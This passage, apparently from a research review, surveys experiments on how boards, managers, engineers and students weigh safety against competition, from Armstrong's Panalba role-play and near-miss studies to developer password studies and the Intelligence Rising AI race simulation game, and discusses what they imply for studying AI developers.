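| Duty to all interest groups | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Democratic board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling participants explicitly that they had a duty to stockholders made no difference, which suggests that the control groups had already assumed one. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 participants beforehand how they would act as managers, 76% said they would serve all the interest groups and only 21% chose the stockholders. After the exercise, control participants rated their behaviour as slightly closer to the stockholder role. Participants' stated values would therefore have poorly predicted how their boards voted.

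The wider duty greatly reduced the number of groups that fought the ban. But most of the shift was to a middle option, so about four in five boards under the two wider versions still let some Panalba reach patients. Democratic boards recalled the drug more often than boards with a wider duty, though Armstrong reports that the difference was not significant. He had also removed two of the drug's three supporters to make room for the new members, so the extra recalls may have come from losing those supporters as well as from gaining a consumer representative.

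Boards in the two wider versions also received the full table of losses, whereas boards with a duty to stockholders saw only the stockholders' column. To test whether the figures alone caused the difference, Armstrong compared 30 control groups that received financial figures with 24 that received the full table. The groups that could see the customers' losses behaved slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. Armstrong had expected the figures to help, because people in Milgram's experiments were more likely to stop when they could hear the victim. Numbers may not remind directors strongly enough of the victims, or directors may ignore losses they don't feel responsible for preventing.

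Armstrong concludes that the new duty and the new figures worked only in combination. His evidence supports half of this claim. He describes no test of the new duty without the new figures, so the reported data are also consistent with the new duty alone producing the whole effect. His sample included 319 groups, but his tables of decisions cover 214, so some of the other 105 may have provided such a test.

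### What the boards had at stake

Nobody's pay or course grade depended on the decision, and no patient was in danger. Participants could have been more callous than real directors because they knew the deaths were fictional, or kinder because they lost nothing by recalling the drug. The control groups still chose the harmful option, but they may have treated profit as the score in a classroom game.

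Armstrong saw signs that participants took the exercise seriously. Many seemed troubled by their decision, and some misread the evidence in ways that made the harm look smaller. Others said they had only followed their role. He doubts this excuse because it was hard to get many participants to adopt a wider role, even when the instructions described one. He counts thirteen studies that compared role-play with ordinary experiments, and two of them found substantial differences. Most of the thirteen concerned matters such as conformity and anxiety, so they provide little reassurance that role-play reflects how executives decide in boardrooms.

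Armstrong based the case on reporting by the journalist Morton Mintz, according to whom Upjohn got a court injunction, applied political pressure, and withdrew Panalba in the United States only in March 1970. Armstrong counts the match between the role-players' decisions and the real board's as support for using role-play to predict decisions. But he had modelled the role sheets on the real board, and they already included the injunction and the political pressure as suggestions. In a better test, participants would predict a decision that nobody had yet made.

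Upjohn also rejected the facts that the participants had to accept. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) quotes a letter in which the company says that about thirty countries allowed the drug and that it would fight the FDA again "because FDA was wrong." Upjohn's real directors may have believed they were defending a useful medicine. The participants had no grounds for that belief except the opinions on a few role sheets, yet most still fought the ban. This makes their behaviour more striking, but it also makes the case less like a typical safety dispute, in which people disagree about how dangerous the product is. In such a dispute, a developer might skip a safety test because they think it is pointless, rather than despite knowing that people will die.

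The results varied little with who took part. Boards of older managers, mostly over 30 and from advanced management courses, fought the ban in 73% of cases, and boards of younger students in 81%. There were only 15 of the older boards, so the true difference could easily be 25 percentage points larger or smaller. To reach serving directors, Armstrong published the case as a questionnaire, with the names changed, in the Winter 1979 issue of *Directors and Boards*. Few readers replied, according to his 1980 article. One company chairman chose an immediate recall, but he was answering a questionnaire, and earlier questionnaire respondents had also given responsible answers.

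Participants were told to improvise "but do not step out of your role", which partly prompted the behaviour that followed. That influence was part of what Armstrong wanted to study, because real directors are also told their duty by lawyers and colleagues, though it would be a serious flaw in most experiments. The Panalba study is good evidence that ordinary people will do what they think their role requires, even when they would condemn the result as outsiders. It can't show what duty the directors of a particular company feel, or how often they face a choice this stark.

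### Judging a lucky escape

Panalba's directors knew that the drug was killing people, but companies more often know only that they took a risk and nothing went wrong. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied what people learn from a near miss, an event in which chance prevented a failure.

In their first study, participants rated a project manager. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later described the scenario in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). The fictional manager is preparing an unmanned spacecraft and, because he is short of time, skips a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In the success, the spacecraft works. In the near miss, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the craft still sends back its data because the sun happens to be in a favourable position. In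 the failure, the same problem occurs with the sun in the wrong position, and the mission is lost.

The manager makes the same decisions every time, and the last two endings, the near miss and the failure, differ only in the position of the sun. Both show that the flaw was real and that he should have investigated it. Someone judging his decisions would therefore rate him about equally after either one. Participants instead rated him about as well after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure.

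The raters included students and NASA employees and contractors, and both groups showed this pattern. NASA staff know far more than students about design reviews, yet their experience did not lead them to treat the lucky escape as a warning. This is some support for using students to study how people judge such decisions, but weaker support for using them to study how people make the decisions, because judging a stranger's project takes a few minutes and puts none of the rater's own work at risk.

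Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and weighed the day's progress against possible damage to its wheels. In one of these experiments, according to the online supplement, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group read an additional paragraph about near misses. The people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

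Some of this could be sensible learning. Suppose a rover's chance of breaking down in a storm is either 10% or 50%, and both seem equally likely, so the overall estimate is 30%. If the rover gets through one storm, the probability that the chance is 10% rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, and the overall estimate falls to about 24%. But a person who already knows that the chance is 30% learns nothing about it from one safe trip.

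Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation does not account for their results. After near misses, people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, giving a manager better statistics may not remove the effect, because the manager may already accept the statistics and still feel safe.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to storms that threaten homes and oil rigs. It found that people become complacent if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. An organisation may be able to influence which interpretation its staff adopt. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a later study of NASA found that staff recognised more near misses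 when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Leaders who stress safety may differ in other ways, so this finding is weaker evidence of causation than one from a randomised scenario.

A developer that releases one model after a shortened test and sees no accident may feel safer about shortening the next test. Players in the AI race game can't learn this way, because the computer makes a single random draw for a setback, after the last round. Experimenters could study this learning by letting some players survive a visible close call between two races and comparing their choices in the second race with those of players who had no close call.

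### What the name of a game can do

In all of these studies the researcher also chooses the wording. *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, is a famous test of how much wording matters. Stanford students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but some were told it was called the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game. About two-thirds cooperated in the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had nominated some of the students as likely cooperators and others as likely defectors, but these nominations had almost no value in predicting who cooperated. Trainee pilots in Israel behaved similarly when the game had Hebrew versions of the names.

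A game's name could affect what players want or what they expect from each other. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested these two explanations separately in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). A friendly name increased cooperation when both players moved at the same time, but not when they moved in turn and the second player knew the first player's move. This suggests that the name mainly changed what players expected of each other. Players in the AI race game also choose at the same time and often copy their rival's last move, so a word that changed their expectations in the first round could affect the whole race.

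Loaded words don't always change behaviour, though. *Neutral versus Loaded Instructions in a Bribery Experiment* (Klaus Abbink and Heike Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) compared neutral instructions with ones that openly described corruption, and found no significant difference in how participants behaved. *Experimental Methods* (Aleksandr Alekseev, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, 2017) reviewed many such comparisons. It found that a meaningful context often helps participants understand a task or leaves their behaviour unchanged, but it advises more caution with emotionally charged language. By that standard, the story about two companies in the AI race game is probably harmless or helpful, and the capitalised words on its buttons are a bigger concern.

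Fernández Domingos and Han told players they could develop their technology in a "SAFE or UNSAFE manner". An Unsafe choice can cause a setback only for the player who makes it. The word "unsafe" is also a poor guide to the payoffs, because at the lowest risk level two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

Some players may avoid a button marked UNSAFE because it sounds irresponsible. But the same instructions mention a "competitor" and "technological supremacy", which, like the name Wall Street, may lead players to expect a ruthless rival and play Unsafe. The published rates of Unsafe play reflect the effects of both the wording and the money.

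### The wish to please the experimenter

Labels can also give participants an idea of what the researcher hopes to see, and some may try to provide it, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Armstrong checked for this by asking 32 control participants, before any discussion, what they thought the Panalba exercise was testing. About 90% did not guess that it was about social irresponsibility. The groups he ran himself also made much the same decisions as the groups run by others. These checks are useful, but people can follow a hint without being able to say what the study is about.

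In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured the problem by deliberately pushing participants in opposite directions. In the weak version, they told some participants that they expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. In the strong version, they asked for the high or low response as a favour. If an experiment's unspoken hints are no stronger than these open ones, the gap between the two groups should be at least as large as any shift the unspoken hints cause in participants who weren't pushed. Over eleven standard tasks, that gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations for the weak version and about 0.6 for the strong one.

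The effect sizes that Fernández Domingos and Han report imply that the share of Unsafe choices varied between players with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that standard deviation, the weak gap is about 3 points and the strong gap about 14. The effect of an ordinary hint would therefore be far too small to explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time. It would also mostly cancel out in comparisons between treatments, because everyone received the same hint.

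This calculation uses numbers from other tasks, and the race game may hint more strongly at what the researchers want than those tasks did. Participants could have thought that the researchers wanted responsible players, or that they wanted a reckless race. The survey after the game asked people about their reasoning and what they had expected from their rival, but not what they thought the researchers expected. That question would be easy to add. For a stronger check, researchers could use the method of de Quidt and colleagues, telling some players that they expect more Safe choices and others that they expect fewer.

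### A control with neutral labels

To separate the effect of the label from that of the incentive, experimenters would need to change only the words on the buttons in the race. Half of the pairs would choose between SAFE and UNSAFE, and the other half between A and B, with the computer randomly assigning a letter to the riskier move. Both halves would read the same story about companies and see the same payoffs. Experimenters would still have to explain the chance of a setback, since removing it would change the incentive, but they could describe it as a chance of losing one's earnings.

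The experimenters would run both sets of labels at two levels of maximum risk, say 10% and 90%, and assign pairs to the four combinations at random on the same days. Suppose the labelled races gave roughly the rates of Unsafe play in the published experiment, and the neutral races gave the invented rates in the second row:

| Buttons | 10% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE and UNSAFE | 64% | 56% |
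| A and B | 76% | 52% |

Each column compares people with the same incentives, so the difference within it is due to the label. Each row compares people who saw the same label, so the difference within it is due to risk. In this example, the rate falls by 24 points as risk rises when the buttons have neutral names, but by only 8 when they have loaded ones. That would mean the loaded names had made people less sensitive to the actual danger, perhaps because they reacted to "UNSAFE" and paid little attention to the percentage. It could also explain why the published game showed no difference between 60% and 90%. If the two rows were alike, that would suggest the button names had little effect.

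The test would need more people than the published experiment, which had between 97 and 136 in each treatment. With a standard deviation of 24 points, a researcher would need about 145 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points, and about 370 for a difference of 5. Allowing for the influence that paired players have on each other would raise these numbers.

Another group could play without the company story, choosing between A and B against "another participant". Comparing this group with the one that sees neutral buttons within the story would measure the effect of the company role. If people took more risks as companies than as themselves, the race game would partly reproduce what happened on the Panalba boards, but with the players' own money at stake.

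## Experiments with real managers, engineers and people who train AI

Most participants who have played companies or executives in experiments were students or online workers. People who run firms or write software for a living may behave differently, because those jobs attract particular kinds of people and teach them particular habits. NASA staff judged near misses much as students did, but they were judging someone else's decision. Other researchers have had managers and engineers make their own decisions, sometimes giving students the same task.

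Professionals could differ from students in how careful they are, in how they respond to a change in their situation, or both. Suppose students skip a safety test 60% of the time when they have a rival and 40% when they don't, while engineers skip it 40% and 20% of the time. An experiment on students would then overestimate how often engineers skip the test, but it would correctly estimate the effect of having a rival, which is 20 percentage points in both groups.

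### Chief executives in a trust game

Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, compared 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills with 126 students at the University of Costa Rica. They anonymously paired executives with executives and students with students, and gave each person 10 units of experimental money. One member of each pair, the principal, could send some of their money to the other, the agent, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The principal also named an amount they would like back. The agent could then return any amount.

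A selfish agent returns nothing, so a principal who expects selfishness sends nothing, and the pair ends up with 20 units. If the principal sends everything, they end up with 40.

In another version of the game, the principal could add a threat that the agent would lose 4 units for returning less than the requested amount. The principal didn't receive the fine. The percentages returned in this table are shares of the tripled money:

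| | Students | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Units sent when no threat was available | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Share returned when no threat was available | 32% | 44% |
| Principals who made the threat when they could | 79% | 61% |
| Share returned after a threat | 35% | 33% |
| Share returned when the principal chose not to threaten | 53% | 61% |

The executives trusted each other more than the students did and returned more of the money, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people reached the top of a company by being selfish.

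Among both executives and students, agents returned the most when the principal could have threatened them but chose not to. Principals who held back had also sent more money, which could explain part of the difference, but the difference remained after Fehr and List adjusted for the amount sent. Compared with the version that had no threats, a threat made little difference to how much students returned. It seems to have made executives return less, though that result is only marginally significant.

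The small fine helps explain this. If a principal sends 8 units and asks for 16 back, an agent who keeps all 24 and pays the fine is still 12 units better off than one who complies. The threat gives the agent little financial reason to obey and shows that the principal expects to be cheated. A much larger fine might have worked, so the result is mainly evidence against weak penalties between people who could otherwise trust each other.

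The comparison can't show that running a company makes people trustworthy, because the two groups differed in other ways that could have contributed to the result. The executives were older and richer than the students, and far more of them were men. Fehr and List also paid the executives $2 per unit and the students only 20 cents, because they wanted the executives to take the game seriously. The game also has no rival, no prize for finishing first and no outsider who might get hurt, so it is much better evidence of whether executives would trust one another to keep an agreement than of whether they would protect the public.

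### What managers say they would do

A survey can put managers closer to decisions about AI, although it usually records only what they say. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States and randomly assigned them to read about regulation or to join a control group. Some read about a proposed law that would require large firms to assess their own AI systems. Others read about a regulator for their industry, existing laws that cover AI, or a privacy law like California's.

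All four kinds of information led managers to rate AI safety as more important, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same researchers. Managers also planned to use AI in fewer business processes over the following year (the average across the sample was about 3.4). This trade-off was stronger in smaller firms and did not appear in the automotive and transport industries.

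The researchers also asked managers to divide an imaginary AI budget. Managers who had read about general, industry-specific or existing regulation put two to three percentage points more into developing an AI strategy, which took about 15% of the average budget. They mostly offset this by spending less on employee training and AI software.

Managers give up nothing by calling safety important, and after reading about regulation they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But none of the four texts made managers more concerned about layoffs, even though one mentioned labour law. This is some evidence against that explanation, since managers who were only trying to sound responsible would probably have shown more concern about jobs too.

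A bigger limitation of the survey is that Cuéllar and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone's firm later used less AI or had fewer accidents. Using less AI is also not always the more careful choice, as Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) found in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, which reports two online studies of about 500 people each. The participants were American adults with management experience, and in one study about half said their job did or could involve such decisions.

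Participants decided whether a company should use an algorithm for hiring or lending. In both cases the algorithm produced unequal results, but less unequal ones than the human process it would replace. A third of the participants saw the figures for the human process, a third could click to see them, and the rest were not given them. Before the second case, some participants in the first study read a newspaper-style essay arguing that AI cannot escape society's biases. This essay lowered their recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations on a rating scale. An essay that urged readers to compare algorithms with human decisions raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

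The essay about inescapable bias also made managers expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz suggest that a firm that returns to human judgement, which is harder to audit, may reduce its legal risk without making its decisions fairer. An AI developer that fears lawsuits could likewise choose the option easiest to defend in court over the one safest for the public.

Presentation also swayed these managers. In the second study, an expert's report against the algorithm lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the expert was a physicist instead of a sociologist and repeated the report's points in mathematical notation that added no information. The same changes to a favourable report raised recommendations by 0.27 standard deviations.

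### Developers and a code of ethics

Professional bodies publish codes of conduct hoping that developers will consult them for hard decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals. The study recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

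Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a company, then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. A randomly chosen half were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others were told that it was based on "strong ethical standards".

The code made no significant difference to the answers to any of the 11 problems, among students or professionals. But with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the study could reliably have detected only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics. The result is decent evidence that a page of general principles doesn't change decisions dramatically, but a code could still have a modest effect.

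McNamara and colleagues' published counts also allow a comparison they do not make, between students' and professionals' answers to a problem resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In that scandal, engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly only during official tests. The paper labels the two answers A and B without saying which one meant writing the software. However, 19 students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. Only 12 students chose A, so A must have been the answer that meant writing it. On that reading, 12 of the 63 students (19%) and 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) were willing to write software to evade a test.

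A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Years of taking instructions from employers may make developers more willing to comply, but a simpler possibility is that more of the students had the scandal in mind. Nineteen students mentioned it, compared with only one professional. Without those 19, 27% of the students agreed to write the software, and the difference from the professionals could easily be chance. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign students to hear about Volkswagen, and those who mentioned it may have recognised the answer they were supposed to give.

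### Asking for security

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues studied how developers store passwords by having them write code rather than asking what they would do. A website should never store passwords as users type them. It should add random characters, called a salt, to each password and then store a hash, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse. The salt makes identical passwords look different once scrambled. A site without these protections works just as well when the client receives it, so the omission, like a skipped safety test, may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

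The first study, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), observed 20 computer science students. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues extended it in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) to measure the effect of telling students that security mattered. Two of the 20 students who were told nothing about security attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who were told it mattered.

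Many of the students who had ignored security said they would have protected the passwords if they had been writing code for a real company (Sophos News, 2019). If so, the study's results would hardly apply to working developers. So the researchers posed as a client who wanted to build a social networking site and hired freelance developers online (The Register, 2019). The freelancers believed it was an ordinary job, so they had no reason to act like study participants.

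The developers behaved much like the students, and generally did not store passwords securely unless the client asked. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that 17 delivered secure code and 25 did not. Some used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The researchers attributed the failures to outdated knowledge and to a focus on making the site work, especially among lower-paid freelancers. The sample was too small to determine how much pay mattered.

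In *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020), Naiakshina and colleagues gave the task to developers at companies in Germany. These developers did better than the students and freelancers, but the changes to the task that had affected the students also affected them. Studying students was therefore a fairly good way to find out what would make a company's code more secure, but not to estimate how secure that code would be.

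Asking developers for security worked much better than a code of ethics did in the study by McNamara and colleagues. One reason may be that the request was part of the job and specified what the client wanted from this piece of code, whereas developers have to work out what a code of ethics requires. If AI engineers are similar, the amount of safety work they do may depend heavily on whether their managers explicitly ask for it. But a request can't give developers knowledge they lack, and six of the 20 students who knew security mattered still did not attempt it.

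### Engineers who build a biased algorithm

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict a person's mathematics score from the kind of information found on a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 new people. Most were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was a graded assignment. The researchers also hired 60 freelance machine-learning engineers, who had worked for almost four years on average.

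The real scores came from an international test of adult skills, so the researchers could measure each algorithm's errors. They also had the algorithms assess pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender.

Engineers in the control group received data with a realistic flaw. It left out some people in a non-random way. If the only women in such data are good at mathematics, an algorithm will overrate other women. A second group received data without this flaw. A third received the flawed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct the flaw. Within every group, the researchers also randomly varied the financial or other rewards for good performance.

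Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Better data helped directly, but about a third of the benefit came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when they had good data. Effort achieves more with good data, so people have more reason to work hard.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but they still tended to err in a particular direction. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it. Most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

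There was no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of unconscious bias wrote less biased code. But two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

This is some of the strongest evidence on AI engineers because it measures what they built under randomly assigned conditions, in a task that affected their grades or pay. It suggests that a developer who wants safer models may gain more from giving engineers good data and tools than from hiring people with the right attitudes. However, the engineers worked alone on a small prediction problem, and none had to choose between fixing a bias and releasing a product before a rival.

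### When choices train an algorithm

People also shape AI systems by supplying the examples those systems learn from. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval tested whether people become less selfish when their choices will train an algorithm that affects others (*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, 2022). Their participants were students in Frankfurt, 161 of whom acted as "dictators", who decide how to divide money with a partner who has no say.

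Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of dividing the money. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st decision on the dictator's behalf, which counted for as much of their pay as one randomly chosen decision from the other 30. The versions of the experiment differed in whom the algorithm would affect. The table gives the share of selfish choices in the rounds where the dictator could gain only at the partner's expense:

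| Effect of the algorithm | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Decides for the current pair only | 66% |
| Also helps decide for a future pair | 68% |
| As above, and each current player gets half of what the future player in the same role earns | 73% |
| As above, but the current players' shares of the future earnings may be swapped | 48% |
| Decides for the current pair only, but their payoffs from its decision may be swapped | 58% |

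Telling dictators that their choices would affect future strangers made no difference. They became much less selfish only when they might receive their partner's share of the future earnings. These dictators also took about 40% longer to decide than those whose share could not be swapped.

Some of this is self-interest, since a dictator who might receive the partner's share has a reason to make it larger. Comparing the last two versions in the table helps show whether money explains everything. A player who cared only about money would choose the selfish option in 80% of all rounds when the swap applied to future earnings, and in 70% when it applied to the current pair. The dictators actually chose it in 59% and 64%, so they were less selfish in the version where selfishness paid better. But this difference was only marginally significant across all rounds, and it weakened further when the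 researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The result resembles the distinction between private and collective risk. If AI developers behave like these students, they may respond strongly to the thought that a model could harm them, but only a little to knowing that it could harm strangers. A small sum of money is a weak substitute for the thought of being a victim, so the size of the effect can't be applied to developers.

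*The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, seems at first to contradict this. Participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. They rejected more unfair offers than the others, giving up money to teach the AI fairness, even when they would never deal with it themselves. They kept doing so in a later session, when their answers no longer trained anything.

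The two experiments tested different things, however. Everyone in the Frankfurt experiment knew they were training an algorithm, and only the people it would affect varied. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't. The games also differ in what fairness requires. A player who rejects an insulting offer gets the satisfaction of punishing someone, while a dictator who shares money gets no such reward. It is reasonable to conclude that people act differently when they know they are teaching a machine, at least in some settings, but not that they become more generous.

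None of these people trained AI for a living. Professional data workers label thousands of examples according to a company's instructions, which leave less room for personal ideas of fairness.

### Bankers reminded of their jobs

A profession could also have a culture that affects its members only while they think of themselves as members. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014) with 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked a randomly chosen group about their work at the bank and the rest about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which results would pay about $20 each.

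Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest people should report wins about half the time. Employees who had been thinking about leisure reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about the bank reported 58.2%. If every false report turned a loss into a win, this group lied about roughly one losing toss in six. Similar questions had no such effect on employees in other industries or on students.

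The reminder changed the bankers' behaviour but not the students', so an experiment with students alone would have missed the effect. This is a more serious problem for using students as substitutes for professionals than a difference in average honesty.

In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo used the same method with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, but found no significant rise in dishonesty when employees were reminded of their jobs. Cultures may differ between banks or countries, or the first bank may have been unusual. Banks can also refuse to let researchers test their staff, and a bank that expects an embarrassing result has good reason to refuse.

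Together, the two studies are poor grounds for saying that bankers are dishonest, and they are a reason not to treat any industry as having a single culture. Thinking about their employer might make the staff of one AI company more cautious and the staff of another less cautious. An experimenter could test this by asking some employees about their work and others about their leisure before they play the AI race game.

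### Professionals against students

None of these experiments sampled the current staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The closest may be the one by Cowgill and colleagues, in which 31% of the bootcamp participants had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, about half of them in general software development. They found that ethical guidelines often fail to reach daily engineering work. But they did not assign anyone to different conditions, so the study can't show what would make engineers follow the guidelines.

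Guillaume Fréchette's *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals Versus Students* (2015) reviews studies in which students and professionals took part in the same kind of economic experiment. In most of them, a researcher would have reached the same broad conclusion about the theory being tested from either group. The professionals were not consistently closer to the theory's predictions than the students.

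The similarity between professionals and students supports using students as subjects, but it may arise because abstract experiments keep professionals from using what they know about their work. In a 1989 experiment, Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin had construction executives bid for imaginary contracts whose true cost nobody knew. The lowest bidder in such an auction tends to be the one who has underestimated the cost most. The executives lost money through this mistake just as students did, even though they bid for contracts for a living. Dyer and Kagel later concluded that the executives avoided it at work by relying on knowledge of their own trade, which was useless in the abstract game.

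AI safety engineers who played the race game would be in the same position. They might be able to recognise a worrying test result or tell when a model needs another month of evaluation, but the game gives them only two buttons and a stated percentage. If they chose as students do, it might only be because the game gave them no way to use what they know. A framed field experiment with realistic test results could show whether engineers notice dangers that students miss.

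## Expert simulation games and language models as players

The race game has only two moves, so AI specialists who play it can't use most of what they know. Simulation games let them use that knowledge, because players may try almost anything a government or company might do, such as poaching a rival's staff or hiding a research project. Other researchers have kept the race game's two moves but replaced the people with language models, which don't have to be recruited or paid. Both methods can help researchers plan experiments on people, but neither is a good substitute for those experiments.

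### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, so two or three people ran each government or company. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

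Each turn represents two years. A team takes up to two policy actions, which it can invent, and decides how to spend its research capacity. A chart called the technology tree shows which advances are possible and what a team must develop before each one. Radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some of their own secret.

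A facilitator then works out what happens. If China tries to steal Microsoft's research, for example, the facilitator considers how much "cyber power" each team has and rolls dice. Dice also determine whether radically transformative AI is safe, with better odds if the team has done the safety research. Often more than one team deploys it on the final turn. Each team rolls separately, and one bad roll means a bad ending for everyone. If two teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that both were safe would be 64%.

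### What the players did

When research was public, company teams almost always ended up racing each other. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, while putting most of their own research into more powerful AI. Near the end of a game, they either left safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team accepted.

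Ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain this. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The time limit may have contributed, because players knew the session was about to end and a team that delayed would have gone home without finding out whether its system worked. The AI race game ends at random to avoid this kind of last-round behaviour.

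Some groups paused before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, and those games often ended better. This resembles Silipo's patent-race experiment, in which players who had been cooperating stopped doing so as they approached the finish.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader, by hacking or by force, to stop it from deploying. The parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement. But the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have given some players the idea of defecting.

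Players also did things that have no equivalent in the race game. One side often led in research while the other led in hacking, so a single successful theft could wipe out years of progress. Computing power became so contentious that the designers added a rule for it at a participant's request. Experimenters could add similar features to the race game, such as letting a player pay for a chance to copy the leader's progress. The best reason to run open-ended simulations is that they suggest features the designers of a two-button game might not have thought of.

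### Why the game can't identify causes

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of the game, lists the game's purposes as exploring plausible futures, finding critical decision points, raising awareness and revealing gaps in research. It does not list measuring the effect of competition, which would require randomly assigning some groups to a game with weaker competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues never did this. They also describe no payments to players, so nobody had money at stake in being careful or careless.

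Several of the recurring patterns also follow partly from the rules:

| What often happened | What the designers had built in |
|---|---|
| Governments fell behind the companies | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalised its AI companies more easily | The American team has to pass extra checks to nationalise one |
| Global stability fell | Problems that new AI products cause lower a stability score unless players deal with them |
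| Technology advanced very quickly | Progress is faster than the designers themselves expected |

Each of these rules may be realistic, but if the designers believe that governments react too slowly and write that into the game, slow government reactions during play are not further evidence for the belief. The rules script company teams' neglect of safety less directly, because a team could always spend its research capacity on safety or wait. Even so, each team has its own victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum.

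The records are also sparse. Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, and also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. The three facilitators produced the published findings by reviewing these notes, listing what they remembered, and grouping their answers. As a result, most of the findings use words like "often" rather than counts. The facilitators had also helped design the game, and they acknowledge that this could bias the findings. The finding that no team delayed deployment is more reliable than most, since the facilitators usually asked teams about this directly and would probably remember a yes.

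Teams playing China tended to take safety more seriously than the company teams did, and at least as seriously as the American government team. Most players came from Europe and North America, so this is mainly evidence about how Westerners imagine China. The facilitators doubt that players who portray a country confidently also portray it accurately.

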